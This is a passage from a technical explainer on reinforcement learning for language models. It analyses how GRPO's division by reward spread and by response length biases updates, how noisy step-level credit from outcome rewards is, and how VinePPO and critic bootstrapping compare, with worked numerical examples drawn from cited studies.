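The weight differs between prompts. In a very large group, $\sigma$ approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the weight approaches $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. Thrampoulidis et al. and Davis and Recht conclude that GRPO with large groups maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over the training prompts, whereas training without the division maximizes the average of $p$. Statisticians have long used the arcsine function to make the sampling noise in a proportion roughly the same at every value.

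| Prompt's success rate | No division, leave-one-out baseline | Division, groups of 2 | Division, groups of 8 | Division, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 | 2.6 | 10.1 |
| 5% | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| 20% | 1 | 1 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The weights are symmetric, so a prompt solved 95% of the time counts as much as one solved 5% of the time. In the large-group limit, such prompts get about 2.3 times the weight of a prompt solved half the time. With groups of eight the ratio is 1.3, and with groups of two the weights are equal, because every mixed pair has the same standard deviation. For any group size $G$, the weight is at most $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 2.65 for groups of eight, while the arcsine weight grows without limit as the success rate approaches 0 or 1.

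Bay and Yearick treat the arcsine limit as the target and calculate how many rollouts a prompt needs to get within 5% of it. A prompt solved half the time needs 11, and one solved 5% of the time needs 69. But the direction is already right with two rollouts, and smaller groups weight prompts more equally, so falling short of the limit brings the weights closer to the right ones if the aim is high average accuracy. Larger groups are still useful because they reduce noise.

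The different weights matter when prompts compete for the same parameters. Suppose a small change to the model would raise the success rate on one prompt from 5% to 6% and lower it on another from 50% to 48.5%. Average accuracy would fall, but the arcsine objective would rise, because the weighted gain (4.6 × 1) is larger than the weighted loss (2.0 × 1.5). With the weights for groups of eight, the weighted objective would fall, because the gain (2.5 × 1) is smaller than the loss (1.9 × 1.5). When we divide by the spread, a small exact gradient step is therefore guaranteed to raise the reweighted objective rather than the expected reward, so average accuracy can fall.

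Davis and Recht point out that every such objective poses the same problem when there is only one training question. The same is true if the model is flexible enough to answer every question correctly with certainty, since that maximizes all of the objectives. Most training falls between these cases, where they say the practical effect of reweighting is hard to guess.

Bay and Yearick estimated the size of the shift from Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with success rates measured over 64 attempts by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. If each prompt has its own logit, as they assumed, problems solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time provide 13.9% of the total gradient without dividing by spread and 24.7% with division in very large groups. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shift was much smaller, from 14.3% to 17.0%.

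The simulation trained on 6,000 such prompts for 150 steps. The quarter that were hardest at the start reached an average success rate of 0.99 with division by $\sigma$ and 0.88 without it. Part of that gap may come from larger updates, because $\sigma$ is never above 0.5 and dividing by it at least doubles each update. The simulated prompts also shared no parameters, so progress on hard prompts couldn't lower success rates on the others.

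Other weightings are possible, and some are deliberate. With many samples, averaging only over the correct rollouts, as in rejection sampling, gives a weight close to $1/p$, which is 20 at a success rate of 5% and 2 at 50%. Thrampoulidis and colleagues study training for success in at least one of $K$ attempts, for which the right weight is $K(1-p)^{K-1}$. For eight attempts, this is 5.6 at a success rate of 5% but only 0.06 at 50%. Unlike the arcsine weight, it is close to zero for prompts the model already solves reliably.

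### Unanimous groups

If all the rollouts in a group are right or all are wrong, $\sigma$ is zero and the formula divides zero by zero. Implementations avoid this by adding a small constant to $\sigma$, so every coefficient in such a group is zero. According to Davis and Recht, a larger constant also moves GRPO's objective toward plain accuracy.

A group of $G$ rollouts with success rate $p$ is unanimous, meaning all right or all wrong, with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For groups of eight, that is 66% at a success rate of 5% but less than 1% at 50%. Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of Big-Math problems would give unanimous groups of eight, and 17% would still give unanimous groups of 64. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) sampled eight rollouts per problem in two popular datasets and found an even higher share of unanimous groups. Only 46.9% of problems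 in one dataset and 27.1% in the other had both right and wrong answers.

DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, discards prompts with unanimous groups and samples more until the batch is full. This doesn't change the average direction of the update at a prompt, because the average points along $\nabla p$ for each value of $k$, and therefore for any selection of groups based on $k$. The relative weights of different prompts also stay the same on average. For example, a prompt solved 5% of the time yields a mixed group a third of the time, but its average update over mixed groups is about three times its average over all groups, so the two effects cancel. Discarding saves computation in the update and makes each step larger, because every group in the batch contributes.

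A trainer could instead redraw rollouts for the same prompt until the group is mixed, which does change the weights. With groups of eight, the weight of a prompt solved 5% of the time rises from 2.5 to 7.3, while the weight of a prompt solved half the time stays near 1.9. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, resampling unanimous groups gave the fastest progress on hard prompts but required 3.5 times as many samples.

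Yang and colleagues also prove that the error they found in the coefficients of mixed groups remains after dividing by the standard deviation. For instance, at a success rate of 5% with groups of eight, the true advantage of a correct rollout divided by the true standard deviation is 4.36, but the actual coefficient averages 2.35 and can't exceed 2.65. The average update in mixed groups still points along $\nabla p$, and only its size differs from the ideal.

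Some trainers try to get a signal from unanimous groups. Mu and colleagues gave shorter solutions a higher reward on prompts that the model usually solved. In one run, this reduced the average length on four benchmarks by about a quarter, with little change in accuracy. For prompts that the model usually failed, they replaced some of its rollouts with correct solutions from a stronger model, but this did no better than continuing ordinary training. The results above apply only to rewards with two possible values, so they don't cover a reward that depends on length, which can take many.

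### Graded rewards

With graded rewards, $\sigma$ depends on how far apart the rewards are, and a rollout's own reward affects the $\sigma$ that divides it. This makes the coefficient a nonlinear function of the reward, so its average depends on the whole distribution of rewards after a step, not just on the mean reward, $Q$.

In a group of two, the rollout with the higher reward always gets a coefficient of +1 and the other gets −1, however small the difference. Suppose a model chooses two steps equally often. The first always gets a reward of 0.5. The second gets 0.6 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, so its value is 0.42. The true advantages are +0.04 for the first step and −0.04 for the second. But the second step gets the higher reward in 70% of the groups that contain both, so its average coefficient over all groups is +0.2 and the first step's is −0.2. Training therefore makes the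 second step more likely even though its value is lower.

Larger groups reduce this error, because one reward then has little influence on $\sigma$. *SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of training models for social conversations, analyzes GRPO with separate rewards for each turn. It shows that the average update approaches a positive multiple of the true gradient, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/G$. The proof requires the rollouts to be independent.

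Larger groups don't help if all the rollouts share the same source of randomness. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of uncertain events. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. This reward is highest on average for an honest forecast. All the rollouts for a question were scored against the same outcome, so the spread of their rewards, $\sigma$, depended on which outcome occurred.

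Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7, and the model answers either 0.7 or 0.99. The average reward is −0.61 for answering 0.7 and −1.39 for answering 0.99. The answer 0.99 earns 0.35 more than 0.7 if the event happens and 3.4 less if it doesn't. Dividing by the group's standard deviation removes this difference in scale. In a group split evenly between the two answers, 0.99 gets a coefficient of +1 when the event happens and −1 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. GRPO therefore reinforces the overconfident answer, whatever the group's size.

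Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on 10,000 simulated questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. Their minimal model chose one of 99 possible forecasts for each category. After training with GRPO, it predicted 0.99 for every category above one half and 0.01 for every category below. The average gap between predicted and observed frequencies was 0.239, compared with 0.002 when they left out the division. Accuracy was 75% either way, since it depends only on which side of one half a forecast falls.

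They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on data from real experiments to predict whether disabling a gene would strongly affect a cell's gene activity. The average gap was 0.292 with GRPO and 0.036 with the division removed. PPO and the leave-one-out baseline, which also don't use the division, had gaps of 0.038 and 0.040. Removing the division fixed the problem in both experiments, which is strong evidence that the division caused the overconfidence.

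Discarding groups is also riskier with graded rewards. Yang and colleagues extend their theorem to trainers that keep a group only if two of its rewards differ by more than some threshold. A threshold of zero drops only groups with identical rewards, which is still harmless. A higher threshold also drops groups whose rewards differ slightly, which can change the average direction.

### Whether to divide by the spread

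The main theoretical case for dividing by the standard deviation comes from Ge and colleagues, who interpret it as a way of choosing a suitable step size for each prompt. The safe size of a gradient step depends on curvature, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. In their simplified model, the curvature of a prompt's success rate $p$ at the start of a step is at most a constant times the variance $p(1-p)$, so prompts that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails allow larger steps. Because the curvature can increase during a step, they can only bound it over the distance that a step may cover by a constant times the standard deviation, which matches GRPO's division.

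They derive upper bounds on how many updates each method needs. Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the bound by 2.5 times the average standard deviation over prompts and updates. This lowers the bound only if the average is below 0.4, which is the standard deviation at success rates of 20% and 80%. The bounds therefore give no reason to expect faster training on a dataset where most prompts lie between those rates. In one run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the factor fell below 1 early on and ended at 0.47. However, a smaller upper bound doesn't prove faster training, and the analysis assumes exact gradients, one correct answer per question and no overlap between the gradients of different questions.

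The experiments moderately support the division. When Ge and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics, it performed similarly with and without division for the first 100 updates. By update 300, training accuracy with division was higher by about 3 points on easier problems and 7 on harder ones, and the gap then narrowed. Division also helped a 7-billion-parameter model trained on harder problems, though the test on new problems came from a single run. On a training set that the model had largely solved, three runs per method showed no clear difference.

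Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that dividing by the spread of rewards favors questions that are very easy or very hard, which they call a question-level difficulty bias. They note that reinforcement learning usually normalizes over a whole batch, which gives every question the same divisor. Their method, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), subtracts the group mean but divides by neither the spread nor the length, so its average update is proportional to the true gradient.

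With rewards of 1 and 0, this is mainly a disagreement about which prompts should count most. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any other objective to plain accuracy, but they don't show that plain accuracy trains better. Ge and colleagues also propose a method that avoids the choice by sampling each question in proportion to its standard deviation and then dividing by the standard deviation. Questions with a large standard deviation come up more often but count for less each time. These effects cancel, so the average update is proportional to the gradient of plain accuracy. With graded rewards the objection is much more serious, because dividing can reward the wrong behavior at a single prompt.

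### Dividing by length

Length division doesn't have the same excuse. When the model chooses a step, the length of the finished rollout is still unknown, and it depends on the step. For a baseline $b$, and leaving out $\sigma$, the average coefficient of a step is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{R-b}{L}\,\Big|\, s,a\Big] = Q\,(1-b)\,m_+ \;-\; (1-Q)\,b\,m_-,$$

where $m_+$ is the average of $1/L$ over the correct continuations of the step and $m_-$ is the average over the wrong ones. If all rollouts had the same length, this would be $(Q-b)/L$, and every step would keep its proper share of credit. In general, the result also depends on how long the right and wrong continuations are.

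Suppose the baseline is 0.5 and two steps each succeed half the time. After the first step, every rollout has 100 tokens. After the second, correct rollouts have 100 tokens and wrong ones have 1,000.

| Step | Success rate | Length if correct | Length if wrong | Average coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 0.5 × 0.5/100 − 0.5 × 0.5/100 = 0 |
| Second | 0.5 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.5 × 0.5/100 − 0.5 × 0.5/1,000 = +0.00225 |

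Both steps have zero advantage, but the second gets a positive coefficient on average because the penalty for its failures is spread over ten times as many tokens. If all rollouts had 100 tokens, an advantage of +0.225 would give the same coefficient. Training therefore favors the second step, even though it is no more likely to succeed and uses far more tokens when it fails.

The second step can gain probability at the expense of the first even when it is clearly worse. If the second step succeeded only 30% of the time, and the model chose equally between the two steps, the baseline would be 0.4 and the second step's advantage would be −0.1. Its average coefficient would still be +0.00152, compared with +0.00100 for the first step.

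The opposite error occurs when successful responses are longer than failed ones. If a step leads to success half the time, and the response has 1,000 tokens when right and 100 when wrong, the step's average coefficient is −0.00225. A slow but thorough method could fit this pattern if it either fails quickly or succeeds after long work.

Dividing by the rollout length $L$ also makes the choice of baseline affect how long the model's solutions become, when it would otherwise affect only the noise in an update. The baseline lemma requires the subtracted quantity to be fixed before the model chooses the step. The baseline $b$ is fixed by then, but after the division the trainer subtracts $b/L$, which depends on how long the rollout turns out to be. On average, this subtraction acts like an extra reward of $-b/L$, which is higher for longer rollouts when $b$ is positive. With a baseline of zero,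 only correct rollouts would contribute to the update, and the division would favor short ones.

The earlier derivation holds for any score of a finished rollout, including $(R-b)/L$. With $b$ held fixed, dividing by length therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected score. Each step's coefficient is an unbiased estimate of the expected score after that step, which is no longer the probability of success.

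Dividing by a constant, such as the maximum allowed length, avoids all of this, and Liu and colleagues recommend it. DAPO divides the group's update by the group's total number of tokens, so a token in a long rollout counts as much as one in a short rollout. Each rollout's length still affects the divisor, but only as one of the many lengths added together.

### Measured effects on length

Liu and colleagues examined five popular open-source implementations of PPO, some of them older than GRPO, and found that all five divide by response length, although PPO's formula does not. They suspect that the practice comes from pretraining, where the division is harmless because every sequence has the same length. The growth in response length reported under PPO may therefore have the same cause as the growth reported under GRPO.

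They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Under both methods, responses grew longer as rewards rose. After rewards leveled off, responses kept growing only with GRPO. On test problems, the model trained with Dr. GRPO was about as accurate as the one trained with GRPO, and its wrong answers were much shorter. The experiment removed both divisions at once, but dividing by the standard deviation treats long and short answers to the same question alike, so dividing by length is the more likely cause of the extra length.

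The effect of dividing by length varies between models. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, compared dividing by each rollout's length with DAPO's division by the total length. Dividing by each rollout's length made training unstable on a 1.7-billion-parameter base model, and wrong responses became much longer than correct ones. Training was stable on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to write long solutions from a stronger model.

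They attribute the contrast to how much response lengths vary within a prompt. At the start of training, the standard deviation of these lengths was 110% of their mean for the base model but only 45% for the other model. This fits the formula, since the division does no harm when all rollouts have the same length. Length variation between prompts was similar for the two models, at 45% and 50%, so it can't explain the difference. But the comparison covers only two models, which also differed in other ways.

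Dividing by each rollout's length can make wrong answers longer, but removing that division doesn't stop responses from growing. Nohara and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model with DAPO's division and no length penalty. On 2024 AIME problems, its responses averaged over 12,000 tokens and 19.5% of them were correct. The best version with an explicit length penalty averaged about 6,600 tokens and got 24.7% right.

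## How noisy the step-level signal is

Outcome reward gives every step the right credit on average, but a trainer only has a limited number of rollouts. Karpathy objected to outcome rewards on these grounds in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. If a model makes 100 attempts at a mathematics problem and three succeed, training makes every token in those three solutions more likely, including any wrong turns. He compared this to "sucking supervision through a straw", because a minute of work yields one number, which the trainer spreads over the whole solution.

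*Knowing When to Ask* (2026), a paper on tool-using models, states the objection formally. If the reward is 0 or 1 and every baseline lies between 0 and 1, a step's coefficient is never negative in a correct rollout and never positive in a wrong one. Using a separate baseline for each prefix changes the sizes of the coefficients but not their signs, so a faulty step in a successful rollout never gets negative credit.

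Karpathy is right about any single rollout. The usual reply is that the model also takes these wrong turns in failed attempts, where training penalizes them, and that turns which lower the chance of success are more common in failed attempts than in successful ones. That holds only on average, and Karpathy's complaint was about the noise, so the reply's force depends on how many rollouts it takes to distinguish the average effect from the noise.

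Suppose that 50 of the 100 attempts in Karpathy's example take a wrong turn that cuts the chance of success from 4% to 2%. On average, three attempts succeed, two without the wrong turn and one with it. But in about 18% of such batches, more successes include the wrong turn than avoid it, so the update favors the wrong turn. In another 21%, the counts are equal and the update favors neither option.

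### Splitting the reward into advantages

As noted earlier, a rollout's advantages add up to its reward minus the prompt's value:

$$R - V(s_1) = \sum_t A(s_t, a_t).$$

Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, derive this for any task in which the action fully determines the next state.

In the worked example, writing the answer counts as a third step. A rollout with a sound setup, careless work and a correct answer has advantages of +0.30, −0.15 and +0.35, which add up to 0.5. The +0.35 is good luck, since rollouts with a sound setup and careless work succeed only 65% of the time. With the prompt's value as the baseline, all three steps get a coefficient of +0.5. For the careless step, that coefficient includes +0.30 from the setup, +0.35 from the answer, and −0.15 from the step itself.

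The variance splits up in the same way. At any prefix, the advantage of the next step averages to zero, whatever the earlier advantages were. Advantages at different steps are therefore uncorrelated, and the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. For a prompt with success rate $p$ and a reward of 1 or 0,

$$p(1-p) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[A(s_t,a_t)^2\big].$$

Li (2026), in *The Variance of Thought*, proves a more general version that also covers discounting and random environments.

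| Step | Average squared advantage | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | 0.0900 | 36% |
| Work after the setup | 0.0125 | 5% |
| Writing the answer | 0.1475 | 59% |
| Total | 0.2500 | 100% |

The work after the setup therefore accounts for only 5% of the variance in its own training signal. A baseline equal to the prefix value removes the 36% that comes from the setup, but not the 59% that comes from writing the answer, because how the answer will turn out is still unknown when the model chooses the step.

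The same formula limits how much the average token can matter, because the total squared advantage is at most 0.25 however long the solution is. In a solution of 4,000 tokens, the average squared advantage is at most 0.0000625, which corresponds to a typical advantage of about 0.008. This fits the differences of a few thousandths that Cheng and colleagues measured.

The contributions can be very uneven. Li shows that a choice between two options contributes $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the probability of the less likely option and $\Delta$ is the difference between their values. For example, the choice of setup contributes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.09. A token that the model was almost certain to write contributes very little, because the size of its advantage is at most 1 minus its probability. A choice between two phrasings of the same idea contributes nothing,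 however uncertain the model is, because $\Delta$ is zero. Li calls the prefixes with large contributions critical forks.

If the model uses a search engine or another tool with unpredictable results, the advantages no longer account for the whole reward. Pan and Schölkopf add a second term for each step, equal to the value of the resulting prefix minus the average value of the prefixes that could have resulted. They call the advantages "skill" and the second terms "luck". These names are a little misleading for a language model, because its own random sampling counts as skill. A correct answer after careless work is lucky in the everyday sense, but the +0.35 still counts as skill.

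### How many rollouts a comparison takes

After a sound setup, careful work succeeds 90% of the time and careless work 65% of the time. Someone who knew only the rewards would have to compare the two success rates in a sample. If $n$ rollouts reach the sound setup, about $0.6n$ continue carefully and $0.4n$ carelessly, so the squared standard error of the difference is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.6\,n} + \frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{0.4\,n} \approx \frac{0.719}{n}.$$

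The true difference of 0.25 is twice the standard error when $n$ is 46. Since only half of all rollouts have a sound setup, reaching that $n$ takes 92 rollouts of the same prompt. Even then, the worse option scores higher in the sample about 2% of the time.

Smaller differences take far more rollouts to detect, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the difference. With similar success rates, a difference of 0.01 would take almost 29,000 rollouts through the prefix, and a difference of 0.001 would take almost 3 million. Cheng and colleagues generated 256 continuations per prefix, which still leaves a standard error of up to 0.044 for the effect of one token, so they could detect such small differences only by averaging over many tokens.

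The same calculation works for the update. The next table shows how many visits it takes for the average update to the parameter for careful work to be twice its standard error. The average is 0.06 per visit in every row.

| Step coefficient | Variance per visit | Visits needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 0.176 | 196 |
| Reward minus the prompt's value (0.5) | 0.056 | 63 |
| Reward minus the prefix value (0.8) | 0.042 | 47 |
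| The step's true advantage | 0.0006 | 1 |

Subtracting a good baseline reduces the number of visits needed by about three quarters. Knowing the true advantage would reduce it to one, because the signal would no longer depend on whether the final answer happened to be correct.

Training doesn't require this much certainty about every step. A small learning rate effectively averages over many updates, so errors in different updates tend to cancel. Training also doesn't require 47 visits to the same prefix, because similar choices on other problems affect the same parameters. The numbers in the table therefore show how hard it is to evaluate a single choice in isolation, and they don't measure how much sampling it takes to train a model.

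### Longer solutions

A longer solution has more steps that share one reward. The quadratic growth in variance that Jang described is a worst case. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, prove a tighter bound. If the reward always lies between 0 and 1, and the average squared length of a step's score is at most $C$, the variance for a solution with $H$ steps satisfies

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(R\sum_{t=1}^{H} g_t\Big) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big\lVert \sum_{t=1}^{H} g_t \Big\rVert^2 = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}\lVert g_t\rVert^2 \;\le\; CH.$$

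The first inequality holds because multiplying by a number between 0 and 1 can't make the sum longer. The equality holds because the scores of different steps are uncorrelated when the current policy generated the rollout. The covariances Jang counted therefore can't all be large and positive, and quadratic growth can't occur when there is a single bounded reward and the scores are bounded. If rewards accumulate during the rollout, the total is no longer bounded, and Wei and colleagues note that the standard bound then grows with the cube of the length.

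The variance matters only relative to the size of the gradient. Wei and colleagues therefore use the *noise scale*, which is the variance divided by the squared length of the average update. It is roughly the number of rollouts in a batch at which the noise equals the signal. The noise scale also grows at most linearly with solution length, provided the gradient doesn't shrink as solutions get longer.

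They measured the noise scale on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pendulum and making a two-legged robot run. When they lengthened the tasks from 5 to 200 actions, a factor of 40, the noise scale rose from 13 to 533 for the pendulum (a factor of about 41) and from 144 to 4,032 for the robot (about 28). Both increases are close to linear. They did not take the same measurement for language models.

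*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) analyzes a task in which $n$ steps must all succeed, each with probability $p$. The gradient's signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to $p^{n/2}$, so it falls exponentially as the number of steps grows.

Li reaches a similar result for a single step in a chain where any error is final. Suppose each step is correct with probability 0.9. To estimate the advantage of one correct step with a standard error no larger than the advantage itself, a trainer needs about 720 rollouts through that step if 20 more steps follow it, and about 19,000 if 50 more follow. The noise comes only from rollouts where the step is correct, because the reward after a wrong step is always 0.

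Models often recover from mistakes, so such chains exaggerate the problem. Each added step also lowers the success rate as well as lengthening the solution, so the chains don't isolate the effect of length. If the model solves long problems as often as short ones, the chain argument doesn't imply exponential growth. It does explain why the model learns so little from a long problem that it almost never solves.

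### Bits per rollout

Information theory gives another measure of how little a final reward provides. A reward of 1 or 0 with success rate $p$ carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 bit at a success rate of 50%, about 0.29 bits at 5% and 0.08 bits at 1%. In the interview with Karpathy, Patel described the problem as learning everything about a long solution from "one final bit", which is correct only for prompts that the model solves about half the time. Otherwise it is less than a bit.

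Toby Ord compared the information per token from reinforcement learning and pretraining in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Predicting the next token provides up to 16 bits per token at first and about 3 bits once the model predicts well. In reinforcement learning, a 10,000-token reasoning problem provides at most 1 bit, or 0.0001 bits per token, and a million-token agent task provides at most a millionth of a bit per token. Ord suspects that reinforcement learning therefore builds deep skill in the areas it covers but less general ability than pretraining did.

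These figures are upper limits, as Ord stresses, and a model may learn much less than the limit in either kind of training. The bits also differ in usefulness. Whether a solution worked is nearly always relevant to the task, while much of what pretraining teaches, such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment, has little value. The comparison is a good reason to expect training on outcome rewards to need many tokens for each bit learned, but it isn't a basis for predicting how capable the resulting model will be.

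It also leaves out how the information is divided among the steps. In the worked example, the reward after a sound setup carries 0.72 bits, but only about 0.07 bits of that concern whether the model then worked carefully or carelessly. The rest concerns how the answer turned out given that choice.

### Steps that make no difference

If a step has the same value as the alternatives, its advantage is zero and the average update doesn't change its probability, but individual updates still do. Suppose a model opens half its solutions with a stock phrase that has no effect on the answer, and solves the prompt half the time. With a baseline of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, each rollout moves the log-odds of the phrase by 0.025, up or down with equal probability. After 1,000 such updates, the log-odds have typically moved by about 0.8, which changes the probability of the phrase from 0.5 to roughly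 0.69 or 0.31. Averaging eight rollouts in each update reduces the typical change to about 0.28, or a probability of 0.57 or 0.43.

This is a random walk, and the outcome reward does not return the phrase to its original frequency. The walk also slows down near the extremes. If the model almost always writes the phrase, it rarely samples the alternative, so the log-odds change little and the habit can last a long time. A useless step can thus become routine because it happened to occur in successful solutions.

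A model can also keep writing steps that no longer help it. It may first learn to write out an addition column by column because this helps it get the sum right, and later learn to produce the sum directly. The written addition then has an advantage of zero, so outcome reward neither favors nor removes it. Text in a model's reasoning may therefore reflect what helped earlier in training.

Two common additions to the reward change this. A length penalty gives unnecessary text a negative advantage, so training removes it on average. A penalty for diverging from the reference model pulls the frequency of a harmless phrase back toward its starting value. Shared parameters can have the opposite effect. A useless phrase whose score overlaps with those of useful steps gains probability along with them, and this increase does not average to zero.

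Random rewards are the extreme case, because no step affects the expected reward. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues point out that the true policy gradient is then exactly zero, which makes it surprising that GRPO has sometimes improved models trained on random rewards. Any change must come from sampling noise or from parts of the algorithm that bias the update, such as clipping. Improvement during training therefore does not by itself show that the model learned from the rewards which steps were good.

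### Values from extra rollouts

VinePPO reduces the noise by estimating the value of each prefix separately. It generates several new continuations from intermediate points in a sampled solution and uses the share that reach a correct answer to estimate the value of the prefix up to each point. A step's coefficient is the estimate after the step minus the estimate before it. Both estimates are unbiased, so the coefficient equals the step's true advantage on average. It can be negative even when the original rollout ended in a correct answer, which answers Karpathy's objection.

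In the worked example, sampling eight continuations before the second step and eight after it at each visit would reduce the visits needed from 47 to about 12. But those 12 visits require 192 extra continuations, far more than the 35 visits they save. For this one choice, using the extra generation for ordinary rollouts and training on all of them would be more efficient. However, the continuations are shorter than complete rollouts because they start partway through the solution, and the trainer doesn't have to compute gradients for them.

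VinePPO took longer per update than competing methods, but it exceeded their best performance in fewer updates and less total time. It also had higher test accuracy at the same training accuracy, so it seems to have generalized better from the training problems. The critics in ordinary PPO often misestimated the value of unfinished solutions and were barely better than chance at ranking possible next steps. VinePPO's gains may therefore reflect the weakness of those critics as much as the benefits of sampling.

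The computation required becomes a serious obstacle for long solutions. In *RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026), estimating values for 30 competition problems, with up to 40 segments per solution, took 100 GPU-hours. In the paper's example, the spread of the estimates fell below 0.1 after about five continuations. This is possible only when success is almost certain or almost impossible, since a prefix with a value of 0.5 needs 25 continuations for the same precision. Cutting continuations short saves computation but loses many that would have ended correctly, so the estimates are too low.

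RREDCoT scores the segments of a solution without generating additional text. It measures how much each segment raises the probability that the model gives to a known correct answer and a reference solution. This underestimates the value of a prefix that leads toward a different valid solution. When both methods started from the same 4-billion-parameter model, RREDCoT did better than GRPO on four of five benchmarks. It answered correctly in 90.8% of attempts on the 2024 AIME, compared with 85.0% for GRPO, but in 58.3% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 60.0% for GRPO. RREDCoT used 1.5 to 2 times as much computation as GRPO over the same number of updates, so a fairer comparison would have given GRPO more rollouts.

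Rare success remains a problem even with more sampling. Li notes that if a solution succeeds with a small probability $P$ after a given step, estimating $P$ takes on the order of $1/P$ continuations, whether they start from the prompt or from the middle of the solution.

### Bootstrapping

A critic can replace the extra rollouts with a prediction. Bootstrapping uses the critic's prediction at a later prefix in place of the final reward. In its simplest form, the coefficient of a step is

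$$\delta_t = \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t),$$

with the actual reward in place of $\hat V(s_{t+1})$ after the last step. If the critic is perfect and the step fully determines the next prefix, $\delta_t$ is the true advantage. Careless work after a sound setup then gets −0.15 in every rollout, including those with correct answers.

An imperfect critic can bias the average update when each step's coefficient is the change in the critic's prediction. Suppose the critic correctly predicts 0.8 after a sound setup but overestimates the value of confident writing, so it predicts 0.85 after careful work and 0.9 after careless work. The coefficients are then +0.05 for careful work and +0.10 for careless work, and the average update makes careless work more likely. Collecting more rollouts doesn't help, because the same error affects all of them. If the trainer only subtracted this critic's predictions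 from the final reward, the average update would still be correct.

PPO usually mixes the two approaches with a method called generalized advantage estimation, which has a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. With no discounting, the coefficient is

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the reward minus $\hat V(s_t)$, with no bootstrapping. With $\lambda = 0$, only the change in prediction at the step itself remains. If the critic is perfect, the terms after the first are the advantages of later steps, which only add noise to the current step's estimate. Lowering $\lambda$ reduces this noise but makes the estimate depend more on the critic.

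*Knowing When to Ask* uses $\lambda = 0$ for segments of a tool-using solution for this reason. The credit for all segments still adds up to the final reward minus the prediction at the start, so the method only redistributes credit. Useful and harmful segments of the same rollout can get coefficients with opposite signs.

Two limits remain even with a good critic. If a tool returns unpredictable results, $\delta_t$ includes the luck of the result, which no improvement in the critic can remove. On long, difficult problems, small errors in the critic can hide the differences between steps. If one prefix has a value of 0.002 and the next 0.001, a prediction error of 0.01 is larger than the difference between them. Li therefore predicts that critics trained on the logarithm of the value will do best on long tasks, but does not test this.

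### When a critic is worth its cost

More rollouts reduce noise but not the bias from bootstrapping, so the better method should depend on the size of the batch. Wei and colleagues make this precise by comparing the direction of an update with that of the true gradient. The cosine of the angle between them is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. For a batch of $B$ rollouts, its expected value is approximately

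$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}},$$

where $\nu$ is the noise scale and $c$ is the cosine that the method would reach with unlimited data. Suppose, for example, that a method with bootstrapping has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 100$, while an unbiased one has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$. With 100 rollouts, the biased method has a cosine of 0.57 and the unbiased one 0.30. They are equal at 1,500 rollouts, and beyond that the unbiased method is better. In the running-robot task, the formula predicted the measured cosines with a median error of 0.003.

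Wei and colleagues then compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. A 3-billion-parameter model learned mathematics with solutions of up to 4,096 tokens, and a 4-billion-parameter model learned to do tasks in a computer terminal over up to 64 turns. The team varied PPO's reliance on the critic by adjusting $\lambda$ to the length of the task. In long rollouts, the actual reward's weight in the first step's coefficient was close to zero with heavy bootstrapping, 0.14 with moderate and 0.51 with light.

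The table shows the batch size from which GRPO stayed ahead of PPO. Where the two tied at the largest batch, it shows the batch size from which PPO no longer led.

| Task | Heavy bootstrapping | Moderate | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 actions | GRPO ahead from 4 | GRPO ahead from 4 | GRPO ahead from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 actions | GRPO ahead from 256 | GRPO ahead from 1,024 | GRPO ahead from 1,024 |
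| Pendulum, 200 actions | GRPO ahead from 65,536 | Tied from 65,536 | Tied from 65,536 |
| Running robot, 5 actions | GRPO ahead from 16 | GRPO ahead from 16 | GRPO ahead from 16 |
| Running robot, 25 actions | GRPO ahead from 4,096 | Tied from 16,384 | PPO still ahead |
| Running robot, 200 actions | Tied from 256 | PPO still ahead | PPO still ahead |
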